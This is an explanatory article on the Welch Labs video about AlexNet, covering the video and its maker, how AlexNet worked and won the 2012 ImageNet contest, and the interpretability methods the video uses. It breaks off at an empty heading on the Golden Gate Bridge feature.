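# The Welch Labs video "The moment we stopped understanding AI [AlexNet]"

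## The video, its maker and its audience

Welch Labs' *The moment we stopped understanding AI [AlexNet]* (2024) is an educational YouTube video about neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current artificial intelligence. Stephen Welch, an engineer and teacher who runs the Welch Labs channel, published it on 1 July 2024. It is about AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. Welch uses AlexNet to show what a neural network learns from examples, and in his title he presents it as the point at which people stopped understanding the AI they were building.

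The video lasts 17 minutes and 38 seconds, according to the listing on Welch Labs. Welch combines computer animation with footage, filmed from above, of himself moving pieces of cut paper around a desk. He credits an older video, Jason Yosinski's "Deep Visualization Toolbox", with inspiring many of the visuals. KiwiCo, which sells hands-on project kits for children, sponsored the video. Welch also credits fifteen patrons by name.

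Welch also sold posters alongside the video. They show activation atlases, which are flat maps of a network's internal responses, drawn as hundreds of small synthetic images. Welch Labs lists its *Large Activation Atlas Poster* at $45 and promises on the shop page to give 15% of poster profits to educational charities. The smaller *Activation Atlas Poster* cost $28. Following the 2019 article that introduced activation atlases, Welch computed the posters from InceptionV1, a later image network, rather than from AlexNet.

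### Layers, parameters and training

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of steps, or layers. In an image network, the input numbers are the red, green and blue intensities of each pixel. AlexNet's output is a list of 1,000 numbers, one for each class in the contest. The class with the largest number is the network's best guess.

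Each layer contains many units, and every unit does the same small sum. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called a bias, and puts the total through a fixed function *f*:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, *a*, is the unit's activation. Suppose *f* replaces negative totals with zero, and a unit has weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 1. Inputs of 0.5 and 1 give a total of −1, so the activation is 0. Swapping the inputs gives a total of 1.5, so the activation is 1.5. This unit responds when the first input is large and the second is small, which is already a very crude kind of pattern detection.

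All the units in a simple layer receive the same inputs, so a programmer can write their weights as the rows of a table, called a matrix, and compute the whole layer with one matrix multiplication. Without the function *f*, multiplying by two matrices in turn would be the same as multiplying once by their product, so a fifty-layer network could do nothing that a one-layer network couldn't.

The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and AlexNet has about 60 million of them. They begin as random numbers. In training, the program runs the network on an example with a known answer, measures the error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

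A network with a single parameter can illustrate this. Suppose its output is *w* times the input, the correct output for an input of 2 is 6, and *w* starts at 1. The output is then 2, and the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to *w* is −16, so raising *w* will reduce it. Raising *w* by one-twentieth of the slope's size, to 1.8, cuts the squared error to 5.76. The next step takes *w* to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3, although no one has written "multiply by three" in the program.

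In real networks, which have many layers, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates the slope for every parameter, starting from the error at the output and working back layer by layer. Each round of training makes only small changes. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains that networks become accurate by repeating this process over thousands to trillions of examples.

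A network like AlexNet is opaque to the extent that people know every operation in it but still cannot say what the learned numbers compute together, or why a particular input led to a particular output. This does not mean that the network is secret. The Computer History Museum has published AlexNet's source code (*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*), and anyone with a copy of the trained network can read all 60 million parameters and, given enough time, repeat every multiplication by hand. But no one wrote those parameters, so they have no author who can explain their purpose, as the author of a hand-written program usually can for each line.

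### The order of the argument

Welch opens with an activation atlas, which the viewer cannot yet interpret. He moves to ChatGPT, which he presents as the same matrix operations repeated many times, with no obvious place in them for intelligence. Because language models are hard to look inside, he goes back to AlexNet, whose layers are easier to picture, and works up through them from edges and patches of colour to a unit that responds to faces. Near the top, each photograph is represented by an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where pictures of similar things lie close together. Welch then shows the atlas again, and the viewer can now read it as a map of such a space. He returns to language models, in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic had located features, meaning properties of the input that some part of the network responds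 to. They had turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model identified itself as the bridge. Welch then tells the story of the 2012 contest, in which a network built on decades-old ideas beat methods that experts had designed by hand. He attributes the result to scale, meaning more data, more computing power and more parameters.

Putting the history last works well because viewers see the face detector before they hear how little of it anyone designed. It also means that the video gives rather little argument for the claim in its title, and relies on the strangeness of what it has just shown.

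The ChatGPT passage is the most compressed part of the video. Medi, in *The moment we stopped understanding AI [AlexNet]*, a blog article that retells the video, describes the steps. The program splits the user's text into words and word fragments and converts each into a list of numbers. It stacks the lists into a matrix and passes the matrix through a series of blocks called transformers, each of which produces a new matrix. The last column of the final matrix, converted back into text, is the next fragment of the answer. The program adds that fragment to the text and repeats the process until it produces a stop signal.

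Welch got one detail of this loop wrong, at 1:40, and corrected it after a viewer wrote in. The video description, which Video Highlight's *The moment we stopped understanding AI [AlexNet]* reproduces, now specifies that the new fragment goes at the end of the original input. Each new fragment therefore depends on everything before it.

Medi gives 96 transformer blocks for the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and reportedly up to 120 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is uncertain, as Welch labels his sources on the model's size "speculative" in his list of references. "Matrix multiplication" fairly describes most of the arithmetic, but it leaves out the simple functions between the multiplications, without which stacking the layers would be pointless.

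Welch does not appear to argue anything about the risks of AI or to intend the title as a warning. Medi's retelling, which follows the video closely, and Video Highlight's outline don't mention misuse, accidents or loss of control. Opacity comes up as a fact about how the technology developed, in a tone closer to wonder than alarm. The retelling ends with the question of whether the next breakthrough will come from still more scale or from another neglected old idea.

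### Stephen Welch and Welch Labs

In 2012 Welch and a friend started a company to build a tool for guitar players, which required him to train neural networks from scratch. He described the experience in the SuperDataScience podcast episode *Building Machine Autonomy With Neural Networks* (2019). He had engineering degrees from Georgia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, but no background in computer science, and the software and textbooks of the time were little help. Learning the subject took him a summer, and he wrote a small Python library of his own along the way. He then decided to make the explanation he had lacked, and set out to copy the style of Henry Reich's physics channel, Minute Physics.

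He gives the same motive in The Aperiodical's *-e^iπ to Watch*, an interview for a mathematics website. He says he started the channel in 2014 because the available material on neural networks frustrated him, and that his first video had 1,000 views by the next morning. In SuperDataScience's *Big Global Problems Worth Solving with Machine Learning* (2021), he instead gives the year as 2013 and says the 1,000 views took most of a week.

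For about a decade the channel was a sideline. Welch led machine learning at Autonomous Fusion, a self-driving startup in Atlanta, and then data science at Mariner, where his team built systems that detect defects in manufactured goods. He also taught a graduate course in computer vision at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. He had therefore trained image networks professionally before he made the AlexNet video.

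He told The Aperiodical that he had gone full time "just last year", probably 2024, the year of the AlexNet video. The interview is undated but probably from 2025, because in it he also dates his video on Euler's formula to the previous year, and that video came out after the AlexNet one. By the time of the interview, he was aiming for one video a month of about 20 minutes each, for "enthusiastic high schoolers, college students" and others with some technical background. He combines overhead shots of his hands drawing with digital animation, much of it made with manim, a software library for animating mathematics.

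In the 2019 podcast he had already called AlexNet the first really big landmark of modern deep learning, the branch of AI that uses networks of many layers, and said the paper was still worth reading for more than its history. He also said that "a lot of the technology had been there before" and that the mathematics of multilayer networks in 1986 was almost identical to that of current ones. He makes much the same case at greater length in the historical part of the 2024 video.

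When The Aperiodical asked him for the channel's highlights, though, he named three other videos: an old one on imaginary numbers (his most successful, though he now finds it a little embarrassing), one on Euler's formula, and one on neural scaling, or how networks improve as they grow. The videos recommended to new viewers in the same interview are on Euler's formula, imaginary numbers and the Manhattan Project.

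Welch also said he was working on a book about AI, due that December. It is unclear whether the book came out on time or whether it covers AlexNet. His earlier book, *Imaginary Numbers are Real*, is based on his video series of the same name and has no chapter on neural networks.

### Views and reception

A stored copy of the video's YouTube page shows 342,468 views. That count is undated and no other has turned up, so it is unclear how quickly the video spread or how large its audience is now. For comparison, Welch said in 2021 that his first neural-network video had roughly 700,000 views, about seven years after he released it. His channel had a little over 300,000 subscribers at that point.

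The same copy preserves a selection of twenty comments. They aren't a representative sample, and people who comment on a video tend to like the channel. About a dozen praise the video, often for its visuals. The rest are recollections, jokes and side remarks, plus a notice thanking the sponsor. One viewer called the live display of activations "life-changing". Another, with ten years in the field, had never heard anyone describe the subject "so clearly and visually". Two singled out the work with cut paper, and one of them was also struck by how few layers it takes before a face detector appears. A viewer who had struggled with layers and activations for years wrote that a few of the concepts had finally clicked. That comment is probably the best evidence in the set that the video teaches what it is meant to teach, though it is only one person's report.

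In the comments, one viewer objected to the title. Another, who had worked on neural networks at a university in the late 1990s, disputed the video's emphasis on computing power. This viewer recalled that slow machines were a problem only for people who needed quick answers, since others could leave a computer running overnight. According to this viewer, the real obstacle was the sigmoid, the function *f* then in use. It flattens out for large inputs, so the error signal fades as it travels back through the layers and the early layers barely learn.

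The video seems to have received no press coverage, and no course page or forum discussion devoted to it has turned up. Teachers may still have shown it in class, since they rarely leave a public record of doing so.

Most of the existing writing about the video is derivative. A set of unsigned study notes, *The moment we stopped understanding AI (AlexNet)*, shows that at least one person used the video to learn. The notes explain well how a network compares a patch of an image with a learned pattern, but they credit the AlexNet paper with the synthetic images that reveal what a unit responds to. Those images came from later research, and the mistake is easy to make because the video moves freely between the paper and that research. Medi's article retells the video without responding to it, and keeps the KiwiCo advertisement and discount code.

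## How AlexNet worked and why it won in 2012

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes AlexNet in nine pages, with enough detail to count its parameters layer by layer. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, wrote it with their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton. The network has eight layers with learned weights. The first five are convolutional layers, which detect small patterns anywhere in the image. The last three are fully connected, so every unit takes in every number from the layer before.

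### From pixels to 1,000 scores

A convolutional layer consists of kernels, which are small grids of learned numbers. The program lays a kernel over a patch of the image, multiplies each number in the kernel by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products. For example, a 3×3 kernel whose rows are all (1, 0, −1) might lie over a patch whose rows are all (10, 5, 0), bright on the left and dark on the right. Each row contributes 10 × 1 + 5 × 0 + 0 × (−1) = 10, so the patch scores 30. Turning the patch by 90 degrees makes the three numbers in each row equal, so the 1 and the −1 cancel and the score is 0. A patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right scores −30, which AlexNet's function *f* would replace with zero. This kernel detects vertical edges, but only those with the bright side on the left.

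The program slides the kernel across the whole image and records the result at each position, which gives an activation map. It uses the same few numbers at every position, so convolutional layers need very few parameters. AlexNet's first layer has 96 kernels of 11×11×3, where the 3 stands for the red, green and blue values. Each kernel has 363 weights, so the layer has 34,848 weights, or 34,944 parameters with the 96 biases. The kernels move four pixels at a time over an image of 224×224 pixels and produce 96 maps of 55×55. Fitting 55 positions at that spacing requires an image 227 pixels wide, so the program presumably padded the edges. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would need about 44 billion weights.

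After the first, second and fifth layers, the program shrinks the maps by max-pooling. It keeps only the largest activation in each 3×3 window and moves the window two places at a time, so a 55×55 map becomes 27×27. The kernels of the second layer work on these maps instead of pixels, and can respond to combinations of edges and colours. After the fifth layer's pooling, the photograph has become 256 maps of 6×6, or 9,216 numbers, which go into the fully connected layers.

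| Layer | Kernels or units | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 kernels of 11×11×3 | 55×55×96 | 34,944 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 kernels of 5×5×48 | 27×27×256 | 307,456 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 kernels of 3×3×256 | 13×13×384 | 885,120 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 kernels of 3×3×192 | 13×13×384 | 663,936 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 kernels of 3×3×192 | 13×13×256 | 442,624 |
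| 6, fully connected | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 37,752,832 |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 16,781,312 |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 units | 1,000 | 4,097,000 |

AlexNet has just under 61 million parameters. The three fully connected layers hold 58.6 million, or about 96%, and the sixth layer alone holds 62% of the total. The convolutional layers still do about 92% of the multiplications, because they reuse each kernel at every position.

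The unusual kernel depths of 48 and 192 come from the hardware's limited memory. Krizhevsky's graphics cards had 3 GB each, too little for the whole network, so he put half the kernels on each of two cards and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. A second-layer kernel therefore takes in only the 48 maps on its own card. The Welch Labs video seems to simplify this by treating the second layer as working on all 96 maps.

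A function called softmax turns the last layer's 1,000 scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

### Training from random numbers

In a reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) describe how they trained AlexNet. They drew the starting weights at random from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The program then went through the 1.2 million training photographs about 90 times, in batches of 128, adjusting the parameters after each batch. It made roughly 840,000 adjustments over five to six days. According to the Computer History Museum, the computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, and he spent about a year changing the settings and retraining.

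The paper shows the 96 learned first-layer kernels as small colour pictures. Many are striped, at various angles and widths, and respond to edges or fine repeating lines. Others are blobs of colour. People chose the number and size of the kernels, but the patterns came from training on labelled photographs, which adjusted numbers that were random at the start. The kernels on one card came out mostly colourless and those on the other mostly coloured, and Krizhevsky and colleagues saw this split in every run, whatever the random starting values. The first layer is the easiest to inspect because its kernels have three colour channels and can be viewed directly as pictures, unlike those in deeper layers.

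### The contest result

The Toronto team entered the 2012 contest under the name SuperVision. The organisers ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of test photographs whose correct class was not among a program's five best guesses. They allowed five guesses because each photograph had only one official label but might show several things. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the contest, gives the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple.

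SuperVision won with an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. Krizhevsky and colleagues got this result by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which they had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of autumn 2011, about 15 million photographs in 22,000 categories. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's photographs gave an error of 16.4%, the figure that some histories give for AlexNet. A single network had an error of 18.2% on the validation images, which the team used because the test labels weren't public. Validation and test errors were nearly identical wherever the team could compare them.

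A single AlexNet would therefore still have won by about eight points. The Tokyo entry was also a weighted sum of several classifiers, so averaging wasn't an unusual advantage. The next three teams were further behind, with errors of 27.0%, 27.1% and 29.6% on ImageNet's results page. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), AlexNet was the only deep-learning entry that year, and there had been none in 2010 or 2011. ImageNet's later analysis found that AlexNet beat the runner-up on nearly all classes, so its lead didn't depend on a few easy ones.

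### How the 2011 winner worked

A team from Xerox Research Centre Europe won in 2011 with an error of 25.8%. Sánchez and Perronnin describe the method behind the entry in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, but their detailed figures are for the 2010 contest data.

The program first cuts the image into about 10,000 overlapping patches of several sizes. It describes each patch with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), a procedure that the computer scientist David Lowe designed by hand. SIFT divides a patch into a 4×4 grid and measures how strongly the brightness in each cell changes in each of eight directions, which gives 128 numbers. A standard statistical method then compresses these to 64.

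Next, the program compares the patches with a "visual vocabulary" of 1,024 clusters, which it learned from a large collection of patches without class labels. For each cluster, the Fisher vector records how far the image's patches lie from the cluster's average and how their spread differs from the cluster's usual spread. For example, suppose each patch is described by one number and the vocabulary has one cluster, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Patches with values of 12 and 14 lie one and two standard deviations above the average, so the first entry in the Fisher vector is their mean, 1.5.

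The real system has two such entries for each pairing of one of 64 numbers with one of 1,024 clusters. The program computes these entries four times, for the full image and for its top, middle and bottom thirds, which gives 524,288 numbers per photograph. It has to compress them heavily in training because the uncompressed vectors for the whole training set would take up terabytes.

The last stage is a linear classifier, which for each class multiplies the 524,288 numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* (Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, 2013) explains that turning the patches into such a long vector makes the classes easier to separate with a simple weighted sum. A second copy of the system uses colour measurements instead of SIFT, and the program averages the outputs of the two copies. People had chosen what every stage before the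 classifier would measure, but that doesn't mean they understood the classifier's half a billion learned weights.

On the 2010 data, whose test labels were public, this two-part system had an error rate of 25.7%, and a single AlexNet had 17.0%. This is probably the cleanest comparison of the two methods.

### Did an old idea win through scale?

Welch says that the idea behind AlexNet was decades old and that scale made it work. The idea goes back to 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described nerve cells as switches that turn on when their summed inputs reach a threshold. Their units couldn't learn. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which he introduced to the public in 1958, could learn, but the Computer History Museum notes that such machines had only one layer of adjustable weights.

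One layer isn't enough for some simple tasks. Suppose a unit should switch on (give a positive total) only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. When both inputs are 0, the total is just the bias *b*, so *b* can't be positive. Each input alone has to switch the unit on, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and because *b* isn't positive, w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive too. The unit therefore switches on when both inputs are 1, which it shouldn't. A second layer solves the problem, but AI researchers had no good way to train one, and by the early 1970s most of them had given up on neural networks.

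In 1986, Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. The convolutional design came partly from biology. Kunihiko Fukushima's 1980 neocognitron stacked layers of local detectors, and the slides *ai milestones* point out that it followed David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's findings on the visual system of cats. Yann LeCun combined convolution with backpropagation to read handwritten digits, work that led to LeNet-5 in the late 1990s.

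AlexNet is recognisably a larger LeNet-5. According to notes on the Welch Labs video, LeNet-5 had about 60,000 parameters, a thousandth of AlexNet's number, and Krizhevsky had roughly 10,000 times LeCun's computing power. The number of training images grew much less, from 60,000 digits to 1.2 million photographs, but the photographs are so much larger that the number of pixel values grew nearly 4,000-fold. The video gives ChatGPT more than a trillion parameters, which would be about 17,000 times as many as AlexNet. That figure is much less reliable because it depends on Welch's speculative sources for the size of GPT-4. GPT-3, for which OpenAI published a figure of 175 billion, has about 2,900 times as many parameters as AlexNet.

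Krizhevsky and colleagues largely agreed with Welch's explanation. In 2012 they expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics chips] and bigger datasets". In their paper's 2017 epilogue, they called the ImageNet data, which Fei-Fei Li's group had assembled, the "essential missing ingredient". DanNet's history supports their view that data was important. DanNet, a convolutional network trained on GPUs in a Swiss laboratory, won four image contests in 2011, but on smaller datasets, and most vision researchers carried on as before.

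But scale explains AlexNet's advantage over LeNet-5 much better than its advantage over the other 2012 entries. Those teams had the same photographs, and the Xerox method had far more learned weights. Each part of the two-part Xerox system had 524,288 weights for each of 1,000 classes, or about 524 million, so the whole system had some 17 times as many as AlexNet. Each part took about three and a half days to train on a machine with 16 processors, so the training time was not very different from AlexNet's, although AlexNet's graphics cards probably did far more arithmetic.

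The important difference was that every layer of AlexNet could learn from the labels, whereas only the final weighted sum could in the Xerox system. AlexNet's training used the error at the output to adjust all eight layers, down to the edge detectors. Krizhevsky and colleagues also found that removing any one of the middle layers made the network's first guess wrong about 2 percentage points more often, although each convolutional layer holds only around 1% of the parameters. Depth evidently contributed something that more weights in one layer did not.

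AlexNet also relied on two recent techniques. One was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, its zero-for-negatives function *f*. Older networks often used the S-shaped sigmoid. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of *f* at each layer, and the sigmoid's slope is never more than a quarter. Ignoring the weights, seven sigmoid layers would shrink the signal at least 16,384-fold, whereas the ReLU's slope is exactly 1 for positive totals. This supports the YouTube commenter who blamed the sigmoid for the slow progress of the 1990s. Krizhevsky and colleagues tested the ReLU in a four-layer network on small images, and it reached a set level of training error six times faster than tanh, another S-shaped function. They warn that the gain varies from network to network, but a sixfold slowdown would have stretched AlexNet's training to a month or more. They say they could not have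 experimented with networks this large using the older functions.

The other technique was dropout, which guards against overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. AlexNet was very prone to overfitting. Picking one class out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits for setting 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky and colleagues applied dropout to the sixth and seventh layers, which contain nearly 90% of the parameters. For every training image, the program sets the output of each unit in these layers to zero with a probability of one-half, so no unit can depend on particular others being present. At test time it uses all the units and halves their outputs. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

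"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" reports substantial overfitting without dropout but gives no error rate, so dropout's share of the eight-point lead is unknown. The same is true of the random crops and mirror images used to enlarge the training set. Two smaller refinements account for little of the lead. Damping a unit's activation when its neighbours respond strongly cut the top-5 error by 1.2 points, and letting the pooling windows overlap cut it by 0.3. ReLUs and dropout probably mattered more, because they made a network of this size trainable on the hardware and data the team had. Welch is right about the main idea but gives this recent work too little credit.

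The later contests are also evidence that scale was not the whole explanation. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives winning error rates of 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, on a benchmark that still had about 1.2 million training photographs. The 2014 winner, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), is the network behind Welch's posters. It had about a twelfth of AlexNet's parameters and less than half its error rate.

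## How the video shows what a network has learned

To show what a network's kernels respond to, Welch uses methods from other researchers, most of whom published after 2012. An error rate doesn't show this, because it only measures how often the network is wrong.

### Activation maps and strongest examples

A screen can show the first layer's kernels as colour pictures, but not those of the second layer. The second layer's inputs are the first layer's 96 activation maps, so each channel stands for something like the strength of a vertical edge rather than a colour. Each second-layer kernel takes in half of these maps, so it has 48 numbers at each of its 25 positions, and there is no natural way to turn 48 numbers into one coloured dot. A programmer could print each kernel as 48 grey squares instead, but the whole layer would need 12,288 squares, and to interpret any of them a reader would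 have to know what the matching first-layer kernel detects. Georgia Tech's deep learning lecture slides, *CS 4803 / 7643*, call such pictures "not that interesting".

Welch therefore turns from the kernels to their activation maps. The program runs a photograph through the network and draws one kernel's activations as a small grey image, bright where they are high. The fifth layer has 256 of these maps, each 13×13, so they all fit on one screen. A map shows where in the photograph a kernel responds, but not what it responds to. A bright patch over a face could mean that the kernel responds to the eyes, the skin colour or the round outline.

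The Deep Visualization Toolbox, which Welch credits, avoids part of this problem by drawing the maps live from a webcam. A user can lean in, turn away or cover half of their face, and watch which maps change. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes the tool and the network it was run on, which the paper calls "nearly identical" to AlexNet. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) uses the same trained weights and reports their top-5 error as 20.1%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 18.2%.

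Channel 151 of that network's fifth layer responds to faces, including those of humans, a cat and lions, even when the size, pose or lighting changes. ImageNet has no face class, although many of its photographs contain faces. Yosinski and colleagues think the network learned to detect faces because they help it identify the classes ImageNet does have. For example, a face makes "bow tie" a better guess than "starfish". They also found detectors for text and shoulders, which have no class either.

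Before AlexNet, *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) reported a similar face-detecting unit in a network trained without labels.

To find a kernel's strongest examples, the program runs the whole training set through the network and keeps the image patches that produced the highest activations. The nine strongest for channel 151 are all human faces. Anyone who looked only at those nine would call it a human-face detector and miss that it also responds to cats and lions. Channel 2's top nine, all dog faces, are more misleading, because with the webcam running the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. Nine patches from more than a million photographs show only the extreme top of a kernel's range. They also can't distinguish the feature a kernel responds to from others that often appear with it. A kernel that responds to grass, for example,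 may have nine pictures of cows as its strongest examples.

### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation avoids the second problem by making an image from scratch. It is training turned around: the parameters stay fixed, and the program adjusts the pixels. Backpropagation can calculate how much each pixel affects a chosen unit's activation, just as it does for each parameter and the error. Starting from random noise, the program repeats one update many times:

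x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

Here *x* is the image, *a* is the unit's activation, η is the step size, and *r* is a regulariser, an operation that makes the image look slightly more natural.

A unit with two input pixels shows why *r* is needed. Suppose the weights are 2 and −3, the bias is 1, and both pixels start at 0. (Pixel values can be negative because the program first subtracts the average image.) With a step size of 0.1, the first update moves the pixels to 0.2 and −0.3 and raises the activation from 1 to 2.3. Without *r*, each later update adds 1.3 to the activation, and the pixels soon pass any value a photograph could contain. If *r* shrinks both pixels by 10% after each step, they level off at 1.8 and −2.7.

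In a real network, fine-grained noise is the bigger problem. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that without regularisation the result is mostly "nonsensical high-frequency patterns" that excite the unit strongly but never occur in real life. They suspect that pooling and kernels that skip pixels are partly to blame, because both create a checkerboard pattern in the slopes, but they don't claim to fully understand why the noise forms. The noisy image does maximise the activation, but people want to know which recognisable things do, so they have to restrict the search to images that look somewhat like photographs.

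Yosinski and colleagues combined shrinking with blurring, and also blanked out pixels that were faint or had little effect on the activation. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that gave recognisable pictures. Olah and colleagues relied heavily on moving the image. Before each of 2,560 steps, their program shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to five degrees and slightly rescaled it, so that only patterns robust to small movements could build up. A third approach uses another model, trained on real pictures, to keep the image realistic. This produces the most photographic results, but makes it hard to know which details came from the network under study and which from the other model. The same is true to a lesser degree of every regulariser, so the pictures in the video reflect both the network and what its investigators found readable.

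Even so, the method produces a convincing progression from simple to complex images. According to Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the images for GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) go from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects. Yosinski and colleagues saw images grow more complex in a similar way in their near-copy of AlexNet, although they picked the best examples by hand.

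A single synthetic image can still mislead. Olah and colleagues give the example of a unit whose image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images at once, with a reward for differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves. All of them had a furry texture, and one of the real photographs that activated the unit showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Other units respond to things with nothing obvious in common, so a single image can't show everything they respond to.

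### Embeddings and directions

Near the end of AlexNet, Welch stops looking at single units and treats the whole output of the seventh layer, called the embedding, as one object. Nobody can visualise its 4,096 dimensions, but we can calculate the distance between two embeddings as we would in three dimensions. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. For example, the points (3, 0, 1) and (2, 2, 3) differ by 1, −2 and −2, so the distance between them is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3.

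Krizhevsky and colleagues used this distance to probe what AlexNet had learned. For each of five test photographs, they found the six training photographs with the closest embeddings. The matches for an elephant were other elephants, and the matches for a dog were other dogs, in a variety of poses. The matching photographs were generally not close in pixel values, so the network had not simply paired photographs with similar colours in similar places.

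Krizhevsky and colleagues demonstrate this with a handful of pictures (the paper's supplement has more) and give no score for it. The result is roughly what one would expect. AlexNet's last layer has to tell the classes apart using weighted sums of these 4,096 numbers, so training pushes photographs of the same class together. The embedding is less dependable for images outside the training classes. When Yosinski and colleagues pointed a webcam at scenes containing no ImageNet object, tiny changes in the input noticeably changed the activations in the sixth and seventh layers.

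Welch then makes the stronger claim that directions in such a space, as well as distances, can carry meaning. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates this with three units. Suppose the average activations for many inputs about cats are (0.8, 0, 0.35). The line from zero to that point might be a "cat direction". The usual measure of how well another input lines up with it is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Activations of (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) give a cosine of 0.97, and (0, 0.9, 0.1) gives 0.04.

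In the video's example, the subject of a portrait grows older or changes gender as the embedding moves in a certain direction. AlexNet could not do this by itself, because it turns pictures into numbers but cannot turn the altered numbers back into a picture. Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested only distances between embeddings, not directions.

For image classifiers, the evidence on directions was mixed. Olah and colleagues found that adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit gave a black-and-white mosaic, as the idea predicts. But directions they chose at random often looked meaningful too, although less often than single units did. This is a reason to be cautious when a direction seems to mean something, because people are good at finding a theme in a set of pictures. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful directions.

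### The activation atlas

The atlas that opens the video combines embeddings with feature visualisation. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, build one as follows:

1. The program runs a million ImageNet photographs through the network. At a chosen layer, it records the activations of all the units at one random position in each photograph, which gives a million lists of perhaps 512 numbers each.
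2. An algorithm called UMAP assigns each list a point on a flat sheet, trying to keep lists that were close together in the original space close together on the sheet.
3. The program lays a grid over the sheet and averages all the lists that fall in each cell.
4. For each cell, it uses feature visualisation to make a small image whose activations resemble that average.

In an atlas of a middle layer, animal heads fill one corner. Fur appears below them, followed by legs and feet, then bare ground, which blends into beaches and open water. Fruit is arranged mostly by colour. A large region shows people, although very few ImageNet classes are about people. The network uses these activations as evidence for classes such as "flute", "bow tie" and "basketball", which fits well with Yosinski and colleagues' explanation of the face detector.

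Welch follows a path across the atlas on which zebras turn into tigers and then leopards. Carter and colleagues trace similar paths, such as one from a single piece of fruit to many, but they warn that a path that is smooth in the two-dimensional atlas may not be smooth in the original space. The projection method, UMAP, preserves only some of the local structure. Neighbouring cells probably have similar activations, but a long path across the atlas is much weaker evidence about the network.

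The best evidence that an atlas reveals something real is an experiment with a baseball. Carter and colleagues compared the activations that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark". Among the images for the shark activations, they noticed one that looked like a baseball. They guessed that the network was using one detector for both the red stitching on a ball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, a baseball should count as evidence of a shark. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top classification became "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball".

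They then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class. The patches switched the answer to the intended class about two times in five, or about one in two when the program could choose the best corner and size. Patches that a computer optimises for the purpose work much more reliably, but here people used a map to predict a specific mistake and then produced it. None of the other image methods in the video comes with a test like that. Carter and colleagues add that not every comparison between classes yields a working patch and that they tested only one network.

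"Activation Atlas" describes other limits of the method. An atlas contains only activations that the sampled photographs produced. Averaging over a cell can hide a feature, and a different grid size or different UMAP settings can give a different map. Atlases of two layers don't line up, so a reader can't follow a feature from one to the next. An atlas also shows common combinations of activations without showing the parts that make them up.

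All of this concerns InceptionV1, not AlexNet, though Welch does not seem to make this clear in his narration. In Video Highlight's outline, he presents atlases as a view of how deep neural networks in general organise the visual world, and one set of notes on the video describes them as glimpses into "models like AlexNet". The poster links in the video's description contain "mixed4c" and "mixed5b", which people who already know the subject may recognise as the names of two InceptionV1 layers. A viewer who has just heard about AlexNet's 4,096-number embedding could easily mistake the atlas for a map of that space, but each point on it comes from InceptionV1 processing one patch of a photograph, not the whole picture. AlexNet's own atlas might look broadly similar, since both networks learned from the same kind of photographs, but InceptionV1 was far more accurate and its concepts may well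 be tidier.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

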